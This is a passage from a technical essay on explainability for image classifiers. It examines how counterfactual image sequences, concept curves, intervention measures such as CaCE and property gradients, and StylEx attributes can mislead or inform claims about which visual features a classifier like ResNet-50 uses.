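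The main test used photographs of galaxies in ten classes. The researchers trained a weak classifier on 20 per cent of the training data and a strong one on all of it, with accuracies of about 81 and 85 per cent. They then generated counterfactual images for the weak classifier. It assigned 98 per cent of the standard counterfactuals to the target class, but the strong classifier assigned only 47 per cent to that class. After 25 further steps that added information about the target class, the figures were 96 and 82 per cent respectively.

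The strong classifier misclassifies one galaxy in seven, so its agreement is only a proxy for correctness. A retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding a full set of standard counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training data lowered its accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 per cent, while adding counterfactuals that went further raised it to 82.4 per cent.

Going further also moves the image away from its starting point. For the galaxies, the perceptual distance LPIPS doubled from 0.065 to 0.132. For handwritten digits, the researchers measured named properties before and after the change, which comes closer to a concept curve. The figures for the digits are average relative changes, regardless of direction.

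| Property of the digit | Stopping at the learned boundary | Going further | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.167 | 0.230 | 38% |
| Length of the stroke | 0.213 | 0.273 | 28% |
| Thickness of the stroke | 0.081 | 0.090 | 11% |

The extra steps increased the change in area much more than the change in thickness. Where the sequence stops therefore affects how the concepts compare, as well as how much each one changes. If ears kept growing after the switch while legs did not, a longer sequence would make ears look more important relative to legs.

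*LeapFactual* correctly says that an image at the learned boundary may be a poor example of its new class. But someone who wants to know what this classifier does needs to examine the learned boundary, including its mistakes. If a small change in ear colour is enough to produce the answer "Chihuahua", continuing until the dog looks like a real Chihuahua would add many other changes and obscure that finding. Anyone who also reports changes beyond the learned boundary should state how far past it the sequence goes.

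### Real photographs and transformers

StyleGAN-XL generated every dog image in *Linking in Style*. Wehrheim and colleagues say that current generators don't capture the full diversity of real data and that their method isn't yet easy to apply to real images. They assume that many features a generator can produce also matter to the classifier. A feature the generator can't produce, such as a rare coat pattern, will never appear in a concept curve.

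When the link and the generator reconstruct a photograph of a pug from the classifier's activations, the reconstructed dog may have different ears from the one in the photograph. The curve should then start from the reconstruction, as in the digit measurements of *LeapFactual*, and the difference between the reconstruction and the photograph should be reported as a separate error.

Diffusion models steered by the classifier's gradients can also generate the images. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME, an early method of this kind, produces realistic images but is slow, because the classifier needs a clean image, which DiME usually has to recover by removing more noise from the noisy one. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine the changes to particular regions of the image. This should keep the background steady, but a mask that excludes the ears would also keep ear area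 constant, even if ears affect the classification. A flat curve from such a method therefore needs to be checked against the mask.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid the repeated gradient search and work with real photographs of celebrities. They describe each photograph by its CLIP code and by a noise pattern that preserves details such as background and texture. They change one component of the code, and a diffusion model draws the new picture. To cross a classifier's boundary, they first fit a weighted sum of the CLIP code that imitates the classifier. If e is the code, u the list of weights and v the direction of the component, the shift is

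−2 · (u · e) / (u · v) · v

Adding the shift changes the imitation's score from u · e to exactly −u · e. Applying it gradually would make every sequence cross the imitation's boundary at its midpoint, so curves from different photographs would line up automatically, although the classifier itself could still change its decision earlier or later. If the component barely affects the score, u · v is close to zero and the shift probably becomes too large to produce a believable face.

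On an artificial dataset of squares, this method produced about 64 images per second, compared with 0.02 for DiME. Only 17.5 per cent of the images changed the predictions of both a ResNet-18 and a second classifier trained to imitate it, a test meant to exclude adversarial examples. A slower method reached 36 per cent.

The linking network did not extend to transformers, where progress has been more piecemeal. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a network to turn a transformer's features directly back into pixels, so that someone can alter the features and see the result. Features with a higher spatial resolution retained more visual information, which matters for a part as small as an ear. Networks trained on image-based tasks also preserved structural detail better than others. The reconstruction network is a counterpart to the linking network and generator,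 but it doesn't locate a decision boundary by itself.

*LeapFactual* moves generated faces across the decision boundary of a CLIP model with a vision transformer, which labels them as smiling or not. The classifier gave the intended label to 96 per cent of 1,024 StyleGAN3 faces after ten steps of the procedure, and to 99 per cent after twenty. *SALVE* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder can find class-specific features in a vision transformer much as it does in a ResNet-18. One feature responded mainly to churches, and heat maps located it on the church building. Other recent work still uses convolutional networks. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), for example, tests its counterfactual method on ResNets and leaves transformers to future work.

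Measuring the ears of a photographed pug as the image crosses a transformer's decision boundary would require combining these parts. It would also require a different way to find the ears, because the segmentation network of Wehrheim and colleagues takes StyleGAN-XL's internal activations as input. Comparing any two generators raises the same problem. If each has its own segmentation network, a difference between the curves may come from the masks. A segmentation model that works from the finished image alone, such as SAM 3, can segment both generators' images in the same way.

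### Which repetitions a report needs

How much of the experiment to repeat depends on the claim. Someone auditing one classifier can describe its behaviour without retraining it, but still needs to test several dogs, starting points and, ideally, generators. A claim about how ResNet-50 networks in general tell pugs from Chihuahuas also requires testing retrained classifiers.

| What to vary | What to keep fixed | What a different curve would suggest |
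|---|---|---|
| The starting image | Classifier, generator, search settings | The result depends on the dog, its pose or its background |
| The random starting shift | Image, classifier, generator | The result depends on which of several routes the search took |
| The classifier head | Image, frozen network, linking network, generator | The result depends on where training happened to place the boundary |
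| The whole classifier | Image, architecture, training data, generator | The result depends on what one training run learned |
| The generator | Image, classifier, segmentation model | The result depends on how the generator draws the breeds |

Changing the generator or fully retraining the classifier requires a new linking network. Refitting this network on new images, with everything else unchanged, shows how much of the difference in results comes from the network alone. Two generators trained on the same photographs may share the same biases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

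The work is manageable. Each generator has to make 10,500 images (20 pugs × 5 starts × 5 heads × 21 frames per sequence), about as many as Wehrheim and colleagues generated for two classes when they fitted their link.

A result based on many sequences can still be uncertain if they all use the same classifier. Suppose, as an invented example, that the percentage growth of the ears has a standard deviation of 20 points between pugs and 10 points between classifier heads. With 500 pugs and one head, the pugs contribute an uncertainty of 0.9 points to the average, but the head still contributes 10, which can't be estimated from the data because there is only one head. With 20 pugs and five heads, each source contributes 4.5 points, and the total uncertainty is about 6.3. The average over these 100 sequences is therefore a more precise estimate for such classifiers in general than the average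 over the 500. For this reason, the results should list the spread between pugs, starts, classifiers and generators separately.

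## Why a concept can change without driving the decision

Suppose the repetitions all agree, and the ears grow by about the same amount for every pug, random start and classifier head. Many readers would then conclude that ResNet-50 uses ear size to tell Chihuahuas from pugs. Wehrheim and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that their method can "identify features (ir-)relevant to a classifier's decision". The argument has three steps:

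1. The ears grow along the sequence.
2. The classifier's answer changes from pug to Chihuahua along the same sequence.
3. Therefore the classifier uses the ears.

Careful masks can establish the first step. The second is true of every successful sequence, because the search continues until the answer changes, so it is not evidence about ears in particular. The same argument would apply equally well to the snout, the coat or the sofa behind the dog if any of them changed. The conclusion follows only if every concept that changes along the sequence also affects the answer, and an example with two concepts shows that this can be false.

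### Two classifiers with the same curves

Imagine that dogs differ only in ear size and fur brightness, each on a scale from 0 (typical pug) to 1 (typical Chihuahua). In realistic dogs the two rise together, so a dog with ears of 0.3 also has fur of 0.3. One classifier depends only on ear size and another only on brightness. With g again standing for the Chihuahua logit minus the pug logit, they compute

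g = 10 · (ear − 0.5)

g = 10 · (fur − 0.5)

Along the sequence, ear and fur both equal the position t, so g is 10 · (t − 0.5) for both classifiers, and both switch at t = 0.5. The images, concept curves and probabilities are also identical. Someone who concludes from the ear curve that the classifier uses ears will be right about the first classifier and wrong about the second.

There are many more such classifiers. For any number a, the formula

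g = 10 · [a · ear + (1 − a) · fur − 0.5]

gives the same values of g along the sequence. The table shows four of them, together with their results for two dogs that don't occur in the sequence.

| What the classifier depends on | a | g along the sequence | g for large ears (1), dark fur (0) | g for small ears (0), bright fur (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear size only | 1 | 10 · (t − 0.5) | 5, Chihuahua | −5, pug |
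| Brightness only | 0 | 10 · (t − 0.5) | −5, pug | 5, Chihuahua |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 10 · (t − 0.5) | 0, tie | 0, tie |
| Ear size, with bright fur counting against Chihuahua | 2 | 10 · (t − 0.5) | 15, Chihuahua | −15, pug |

In the last row, brighter fur makes the classifier less likely to answer "Chihuahua", yet the fur gets steadily brighter as the answer moves towards "Chihuahua". So a rising curve doesn't even show the direction of a concept's effect.

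A picture of a dog with large ears and dark fur would distinguish these classifiers. Even many more sequences of realistic dogs would not, and neither would comparing the classifiers' accuracy, which is the same on every realistic dog.

Real dogs are less uniform, and some Chihuahuas are dark. Such exceptions help separate the effect of ear size on g from that of brightness. But if the two have a correlation of 0.95, estimating their separate effects takes about ten times as many images as it would if they were uncorrelated.

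### What the link and the generator can add

The sequences in *Linking in Style* have an advantage over this example, because the search follows the classifier's weights. The resulting pictures can still show changes that the classifier doesn't use, because the linking network and the generator can both add them when turning the shift into a picture of a dog.

Because the linking network is a regression, it reproduces whatever usually accompanies an activation in its training images. Suppose half of these images show pugs and half show Chihuahuas. Within each breed, ear size and brightness are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but the breeds' averages differ by 4 on both. Across all the images, the difference between breeds contributes 4 to the variance of each property and variation within each breed contributes 1, so the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8.

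Now suppose the classifier's activations record ear size exactly and contain nothing about the fur. The best least-squares prediction of brightness, measured from the average, is

predicted brightness = 0.8 · ear size

Each unit of ear growth therefore comes with 0.8 units of brightening in the image, even though this classifier cannot detect brightness. If the activations also encoded brightness exactly, the regression would use that information and the 0.8 would fall to zero. If they encoded it with random noise as large as the variation in brightness, the figure would be 0.59.

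The less information the classifier keeps about a property, the more the link adds. Even a property that the classifier doesn't represent at all can have a smooth, rising concept curve, because the link's regression predicts it from properties that the classifier does represent. Fitting the link to several breeds at once makes this more likely, because all the properties that differ between the breeds then become correlated.

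The generator also has correlations between concepts. StyleGAN-XL was trained on photographs to generate images of dogs, and its training does not require separate directions in W for the ears and the coat. Even a perfect link could therefore supply a code that lengthens the ears and narrows the snout. Fitting the link to more images would not remove this effect.

When two concepts change together, it is also hard to tell afterwards which network linked the changes. Wehrheim and colleagues found overlap between the units for snout, ears and head, but this could arise even if the classifier kept these parts separate and the link or the generator combined them.

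### What the classifier's response to the picture establishes

A good reply to these objections is that the search feeds the generated picture back into ResNet-50, so the classifier's prediction changes in response to the finished image, whatever the link and the generator added to it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across photographs, because altering the picture changes the prediction.

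But the experiment changed everything at once, so it shows only that the changes together are enough to switch this classifier's answer from pug to Chihuahua. Any single change might not have been enough by itself, and the answer might have switched without it. In the following invented example, g starts at −6 and the effects of four changes simply add up to 8, so g ends at 2.

| Change in the picture | Effect on g | g with this change alone | g with all the other changes |
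|---|---|---|---|
| Paler coat | 4 | −2, pug | −2, pug |
| Narrower snout | 3 | −3, pug | −1, pug |
| Larger ears | 1 | −5, pug | 1, Chihuahua |
| Different background | 0 | −6, pug | 2, Chihuahua |

No single change is enough to switch the classifier's answer. The coat and the snout must both change, since undoing either change returns the answer to pug. Changing the ears helps a little, but the answer would have switched without it. Changing the background has no effect, even if the background changed more than anything else in the picture.

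Which changes count as necessary also depends on where the sequence ends. If the effects were slightly smaller and g finished at 0.1 instead of 2, removing a contribution of 1 would change the answer back to "pug", so the change in the ears would count as necessary too. The search in *Linking in Style* stops at its first success, so its last image probably lies close to the boundary, where even minor contributions can be decisive. Reporting each concept's effect on g is more informative than sorting concepts into necessary and unnecessary ones.

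Concepts can also interact, so their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a classifier might respond to large ears only when the coat is pale. For an animal with small ears and a dark coat, changing either feature alone would then do nothing, but changing both could switch the classifier's answer. There would be no single correct way to divide the credit between the two changes.

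Feeding the picture back to the classifier also can't detect changes that the link added but the classifier ignores, which are the ones that make a concept curve misleading. For example, if the link brightened the fur and the classifier ignores brightness, the classifier gives the same answer with or without the brightening.

### When a curve stays flat

A flat curve invites the opposite mistake. Suppose a classifier computes

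g = 10 · (ear + leg − 1)

where leg is the length of the legs, and the legs stay at 0.5 throughout the sequence. The answer switches when the ears reach 0.5. The leg curve is perfectly flat, but legs matter exactly as much as ears to this classifier. Had the dog's legs been at 0.2, the switch would not have come until the ears reached 0.8.

The legs may stay the same for reasons unrelated to their importance. The generator may rarely produce pugs with longer legs, or the identity term may heavily penalize such a change. The search can also miss a relevant concept because its loss gives the pug logit a weight of only 0.6. Suppose lengthening the legs by one unit raises the pug logit by 1 and the Chihuahua logit by 0.6. The two class terms in the loss then cancel, so they do not push the search to alter the legs, even though shortening them by one unit would move g towards Chihuahua by 0.4.

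A flat curve is still informative. A concept with a large effect on g will usually affect the loss too, and the search would tend to change it if the link and the generator allowed it to. If legs stay constant in many sequences, although the same generator can readily produce dogs with longer and shorter legs, that is some evidence that legs matter little for this pair of breeds. It is not evidence about other pairs. Having four legs, which pugs and Chihuahuas share, may well help to distinguish either breed from a fish.

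### The outline of an ear and the fur on it

Even if the classifier uses something about the ears, it may be something other than their area. A larger ear also has more fur, a longer outline and perhaps a sharper tip, and the classifier could depend on any of these.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the long-held assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Their test pictures were much like the large-eared dark dog in the example above. A cat's shape and fur normally occur together, so they used style transfer, an image-editing technique, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories of animals and objects, and showed them to people and to four networks.

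Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. When people chose one of those two categories, they chose the shape's 95.9 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50 did so only 22.1 per cent of the time. This preference for texture was not built into the architecture. Another ResNet-50, trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings so that texture was useless as a clue, chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers still included the correct class for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, although a patch of that size will rarely contain a whole ear.

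*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes how far this result goes and raises three objections to the design. The transferred textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture's category a larger share of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

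Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured the effect on accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6-by-6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures under these conditions. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

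| Who or what classified the pictures | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The very large drop in the second column supports the claim about local shape. The artificial edges between the squares cause part of the drop, but a control experiment suggests that they don't cause most of it. With an 8-by-8 grid, drawing only the grid lines on an intact picture left the basic ResNet-50 with 54 per cent by the same measure, while shuffling the squares left it with 7 per cent.

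The evidence that texture matters less is weaker, because the two treatments differ in strength. By the study's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger blur gave broadly similar results on other image collections, but it also removed more of the shape.

Retained accuracy can also hide a real dependence. For the classifier that depends equally on ears and fur, a typical Chihuahua has a value of 1 for both, so g is 5. Setting the fur to a neutral 0.5 lowers g to 2.5, and the answer remains "Chihuahua". Accuracy on such dogs would not fall, even though half of this classifier's evidence comes from fur. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 pictures with high confidence, which makes it more likely that retained accuracy hides a dependence in this way.

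The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still recognise most objects when the texture is faint. The average over all classes is also a poor guide to dog breeds. In a further test, 88 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes depended more on local shape than on texture, but Burgert and colleagues list the Chesapeake Bay retriever among the classes with unusually high dependence on texture.

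A classifier that relies on local shape could use ears, since a fold or a pointed tip fits into a small patch. But the ear-area curve can't show whether area itself affects the decision. If ResNet-50 responds to the pointed tip, area will rise along with it without having any effect of its own. The two ResNet-50s in the table also differ, so a finding about one may not hold for the other, even though they share an architecture.

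### Whether a list of concepts reproduces the classifier's output

Another way to examine a claim about concepts is to ask whether they are enough to calculate what the classifier would say. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, apply this test to methods that discover concepts automatically. Such a method gives each class a few directions in the classifier's activations, each with an importance score. Kumar and Ahuja multiply the strength of each concept in an image by its importance and add up the results:

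estimated logit(c) = sum of importance(c, k) · strength(c, k) over the concepts k of class c

They then compare the estimates with the real output across all classes. One of their two measures is the average error in the logits. The other compares probabilities:

error = ½ · sum of |p(c) − q(c)| over all classes c

Here p(c) is the classifier's probability for class c, and q(c) is the probability calculated from the concepts. The error is 0 if the two distributions agree completely and 1 if they don't overlap.

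Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure on the weights of the classifier's own last layer, which had to be a perfect explanation, and the error was 0. Replacing the importance scores with random numbers raised the error to 0.86, and randomising the directions as well raised it to 0.88. An older measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it never used the importances. Even with random importances, the calculation picked the same top class as the classifier for 97.5 per cent of images, so agreement on the top class is a very weak test.

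Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of objects, allowing about five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, at 0.195. HU-MCD, which represents each concept by a group of directions, had an error of 0.384, and CRAFT, which splits activations into non-negative parts, had an error of 0.878. All three matched the classifier's top class for more than 90 per cent of images. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the model.

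An error of 0.195 matters most near a decision boundary. If the classifier gives a pug a probability of 0.95, moving 0.195 to Chihuahua leaves the answer unchanged. If it gives a frame near the boundary 0.55 for pug and 0.45 for Chihuahua, the same error can produce 0.355 and 0.645, which wrongly changes the answer to Chihuahua. Most of the seven methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja believe this is one reason for the large errors on other images. Intermediate frames may also be unusually difficult for these methods, because a dog halfway between two breeds doesn't closely match the images of either one.

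Five concepts per class can hardly reproduce everything that 2,048 activations contribute, so "unfaithful" is a strong word for some of these results. But adding concepts didn't reliably help. Several methods improved only marginally or got worse, while HU-MCD and its predecessor MCD improved and then levelled off. The test also applies only to the last layer, where a weighted sum correctly describes the calculation.

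A low error would not prove that the classifier uses the named concepts, either. In the example with two classifiers, fur brightness correctly predicts the ear classifier's output for every realistic dog. An explanation that names only fur would have an error of 0 on those images and still be wrong.

*Linking in Style* doesn't give importance scores for its concept curves, so they can't yet be tested this way. Someone could fit a weighted sum of the 45 measurements to g, but a single sequence has only 21 frames. With 45 adjustable weights, many different sums will usually match g exactly in every frame, including some that give the ears no weight. The fit would need many dogs whose ears, coats and snouts vary separately, and it should then predict g for dogs not used in the fitting.

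## Testing a concept by changing it alone

An image of a dog with large ears and dark fur would distinguish a classifier that depends on ear size from one that depends on brightness, even if their concept curves are identical. An intervention creates such an image by enlarging the pug's ears and leaving the coat, snout and background unchanged. If g, the Chihuahua logit minus the pug logit, is higher for the edited image than for the original, then ear size affects this classifier's scores for this dog. If g rises above zero, the larger ears alone were enough to change the classification from pug to Chihuahua.

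Changing only one concept in an image is hard. Software that enlarges a dog's ears may also brighten them. Even if only the ears change, the result, such as a pug with a Chihuahua's ears, may be unlike any image in the classifier's training data.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the intervention a definition. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect on a classifier f is

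CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output and E is the average over the images that some process generates. do(C = 1) means setting the concept to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't, and these usually differ in other ways too.

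Goyal and colleagues used pictures of a single coloured bar to show how much a concept's true effect can differ from other estimates of it. A small network classified the bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. The researchers could easily measure the true effect of colour by redrawing the same bar in the other colour. They compared this effect with the plain difference in the network's output between red and green pictures, and with the result from TCAV, which turns example images into a concept direction.

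| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Difference between existing pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour, but the existing pictures still show a difference of 0.21 because red bars are more often horizontal. A concept curve can mislead in the same way if it is read as the concept's effect on the network's output. In the last row, the network does use colour, but the effect is much smaller than the difference of 1.00.

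Photographs are harder to redraw, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that takes a class, a value for the concept and a random code, and changed only the value for the concept. One of their tests used photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into some of them, so that the true effect was again known. In the most biased version, the true effect was 0.694. Comparing two generated pictures gave an estimate of 0.651, but comparing a real photograph with a generated counterpart gave only 0.345. The second estimate may be less accurate because a photograph and a generated picture also differ in whatever the generator fails to reproduce. For the pug, it is therefore safer to compare the generated pug with the same generated pug with larger ears.

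The generator can also repeat the correlation that the test should remove. If cars and bicycles often appear together in its training photographs, it may add a car along with a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks, which they ran on coloured handwritten digits. In the first, the concept is the class itself, which should have a large effect. They measured an effect of 0.152, where the maximum was about 0.2. In the second, the concept is a meaningless label assigned by a coin toss, and the measured effect was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both doesn't prove it right.

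CaCE is an average, so opposite effects cancel. If larger ears raised the Chihuahua probability by 0.3 for half of all pugs and lowered it by 0.3 for the other half, CaCE would be zero. CaCE also treats a concept as either present or absent, but ear size varies continuously.

### Changing a concept by degrees

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, extended the idea to gradual changes in a single picture. They used an image editor that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The editor is a diffusion model. At each step of noise removal, it estimates the noise twice, once with the instruction and once without, and combines the two:

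estimate = e(without) + s · [e(with) − e(without)]

The number s sets how strongly the editor follows the instruction. Raising it from about 1 to about 15 gives a series of pictures in which a pale dog gradually turns dark. The classifier labels each one, and the effect of the concept is the expected property gradient magnitude:

score = (1/N) · sum of |change in F per step at picture i| over all N pictures

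F is the classifier's probability for one class. A score of 0.01 means the probability changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two images, the score is |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the size of the change that CaCE would average over many images.

Changing a concept in gradual steps can reveal an effect that reverses partway. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. A classifier that estimates age may predict "old" for the grey hair and "young" again for the white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the brown and white hair would show no effect.

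Since the formula adds up absolute changes, random fluctuations in the output also produce a positive score. To account for this, a permutation test shuffles the outputs into 10,000 random orders and computes the score for each. If the real outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average step is 0.1. In the shuffled order 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, it is 0.25. A smooth response therefore has an unusually low score for the values it contains. Penzel and Denzler call a response significant if chance would produce a score that extreme less than 1 per cent of the time. A significant result shows that the outputs depend on the order of the edits, but not that the effect is large.

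### Cats, dogs and the colour of their fur

To test whether the score detects a known dependence, Penzel and Denzler trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. A vision-language model sorted the photographs by fur colour, and the researchers checked the results by hand. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), gives the accuracies in per cent.

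| Training photographs | Tested on all photographs | Tested on dark cats and light dogs | Tested on light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 69.4 | 93.9 | 45.8 |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 70.9 | 48.5 | 92.8 |

The two biased classifiers rely on fur colour, but not exclusively. A classifier that used only fur colour would get almost every picture wrong when the colours were reversed, whereas these two got about half wrong.

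Penzel and Denzler then made two series of edits to one photograph of a light-furred dog, darkening the fur in one series and the background in the other.

| Classifier | Score for fur colour | Answer switched | Score for background | Answer switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Trained on dark cats | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Trained on dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

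The score separates fur from background by a factor of more than ten for every classifier, but it hardly distinguishes the classifiers from each other. The unbiased classifier's score is 91 per cent of that of the classifier trained on dark cats, yet its prediction stayed "dog" throughout, while the predictions of both biased classifiers changed with the fur.

A classifier can therefore be sensitive to a concept without changing its answer when the concept changes. Suppose darker fur raises the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.48 in one classifier and from 0.30 to 0.76 in another. The probability rises by 0.46 in both, but only the second classifier switches its answer to "cat". Whether the answer changes depends on both the strength of the effect and how far the picture started from the boundary.

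The score can also be high because the output goes back and forth. In the earlier version, s rises from 1.05 to 14.7 in 91 steps of 0.15. If the published score covers all of them, 0.0099 per step adds up to a total movement of about 0.90. A probability that never crosses 0.5 can't rise that far, so the unbiased classifier's output must have risen and fallen, perhaps more than once. Reports of this score for a dog's ears should therefore include the curve of outputs.

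All six scores in the table are statistically significant, even the score of 0.00006. With so many steps, the permutation test can detect an orderly response that is far too small to matter to the classifier's answer.

Averages over more pictures separated the classifiers much better, so the single dog was a poor guide to how much they differ in general. For an edit that lightened every dark-furred cat in the test set, the mean scores were 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs. Penzel and Denzler also found that the predicted class changed at different editing strengths in different pictures, so an average curve looks more gradual than the individual ones.

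All these scores are changes in probability, which understate an effect when the picture starts far from the boundary. For a pug picture that starts far from it, the effect on g is the better measure.

### What heat maps miss

Penzel and Denzler tested how well their score and six heat-map methods predicted whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the heat maps, they measured how much the map changed between the original and edited pictures, assuming that a large change in the map goes with a change in the answer. They used the threshold that gave each method, including their own, its highest accuracy. They used 150 test images per class and resampled them ten times.

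For the classifier trained on dark cats, the score was right in 84.27 per cent of cases, compared with 67.70 per cent for the best heat map. For the classifier trained on dark dogs, the figures were 82.20 and 67.10 per cent. The score had almost no advantage for the unbiased classifier, where the figures were 86.13 and 84.83 per cent. Few of the edits probably switched that classifier's answer, so a method that always predicted "no switch" would have done nearly as well.

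The comparison favours the score, because computing it requires the classifier's output for every edited picture. Those outputs already show whether the answer switched, so the score is hardly a prediction. The more interesting result may be that, even with the best possible threshold, predictions based on the amount of movement were wrong about switching for about one picture in six.

Some photographs of harmless moles contain colourful patches on the skin, and a classifier can learn to associate these patches with harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network on images in which half of the harmless moles had a patch, and again on images without patches. They then blended patches into ten photographs of melanoma, varying the patches from invisible to fully opaque. A ResNet-18 scored 0.00531 after training with patches and 0.00061 after training without them, and the version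 trained with patches changed its answer, on average, from melanoma to harmless. The corresponding scores for a vision transformer were 0.00208 and 0.00016.

This edit isolates a single concept much better than a change of fur colour does, because the software can add a patch without redrawing the mole. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, dermatologists could name differences that nobody had suspected. With this method, someone had to suspect the patches first, but could then measure their effect directly.

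The measured effect also applies only to one network at one point in its training. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler turned a young person's hair grey in a photograph and tested age classifiers after each of 100 rounds of training. A DenseNet-121 classified the original photograph correctly every time, yet its sensitivity to grey hair rose and fell sharply, even late in training. Two equally accurate versions of a dog classifier could likewise differ in how sensitive they are to changes in the ears.

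### Changing one coordinate of the generator

A researcher who uses a written instruction has to name the concept in advance. StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, first looks for concepts that affect the classifier, and these are named afterwards.

Its generator, a form of StyleGAN2, has a list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which each control one visible property. Lang and colleagues trained the generator together with the classifier they wanted to explain. They gave the generator the output the classifier should produce, and penalised it when the classifier's output for the reconstructed image differed from its output for the original. An encoder converts a real photograph into a code, so the method isn't limited to generated animals.

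The software then raises and lowers each coordinate in many images and records the change in the target class's logit. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect as an attribute and sets aside the images on which that change had a large effect. It repeats the search on the remaining images until it has enough attributes or no images are left. If raising and lowering a coordinate both increase the average logit, the software discards that coordinate as inconsistent.

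For a classifier of cats and dogs, the leading attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or drooping ears. When someone changed the ears through a single coordinate, the classifier's output changed too. But this classifier separated cats from dogs, so the result doesn't show that ears matter for telling two breeds of dog apart.

Changing a single attribute was seldom enough to switch the classifier's answer. Lang and colleagues changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the answer switched. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

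| Classifier | Switched, generator trained with the classifier | Switched, generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Disease of the retina | 100% | 0% |

Switching the classifier's label on 94 per cent of the cat and dog images required changing 40 attributes. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual difference between the two animals. A report that showed only the pointed ears would leave out most of these attributes.

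The last row shows a risk for *Linking in Style*, which also uses a generator trained without the classifier. The separately trained retina generator produced only healthy-looking eyes, so no edit could show the disease. StyleGAN-XL can generate both pugs and Chihuahuas, but it may leave out some finer detail that ResNet-50 depends on.

Lang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw animations of two attributes and had to decide which of the two another animation showed. For cats and dogs they were right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for coordinates chosen by an earlier method. Other participants described the changes in a few words, and their descriptions of nearly every coordinate had a word in common.

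These tests show whether people can recognise a change, but they don't establish that nothing else changed. Everyone may write "ears" even if the coordinate also narrows the snout slightly. Training even encourages such combinations, because it rewards coordinates for moving the classifier's output. Measuring the other parts before and after the change would be a better test than asking more people.

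### Birds with removable parts

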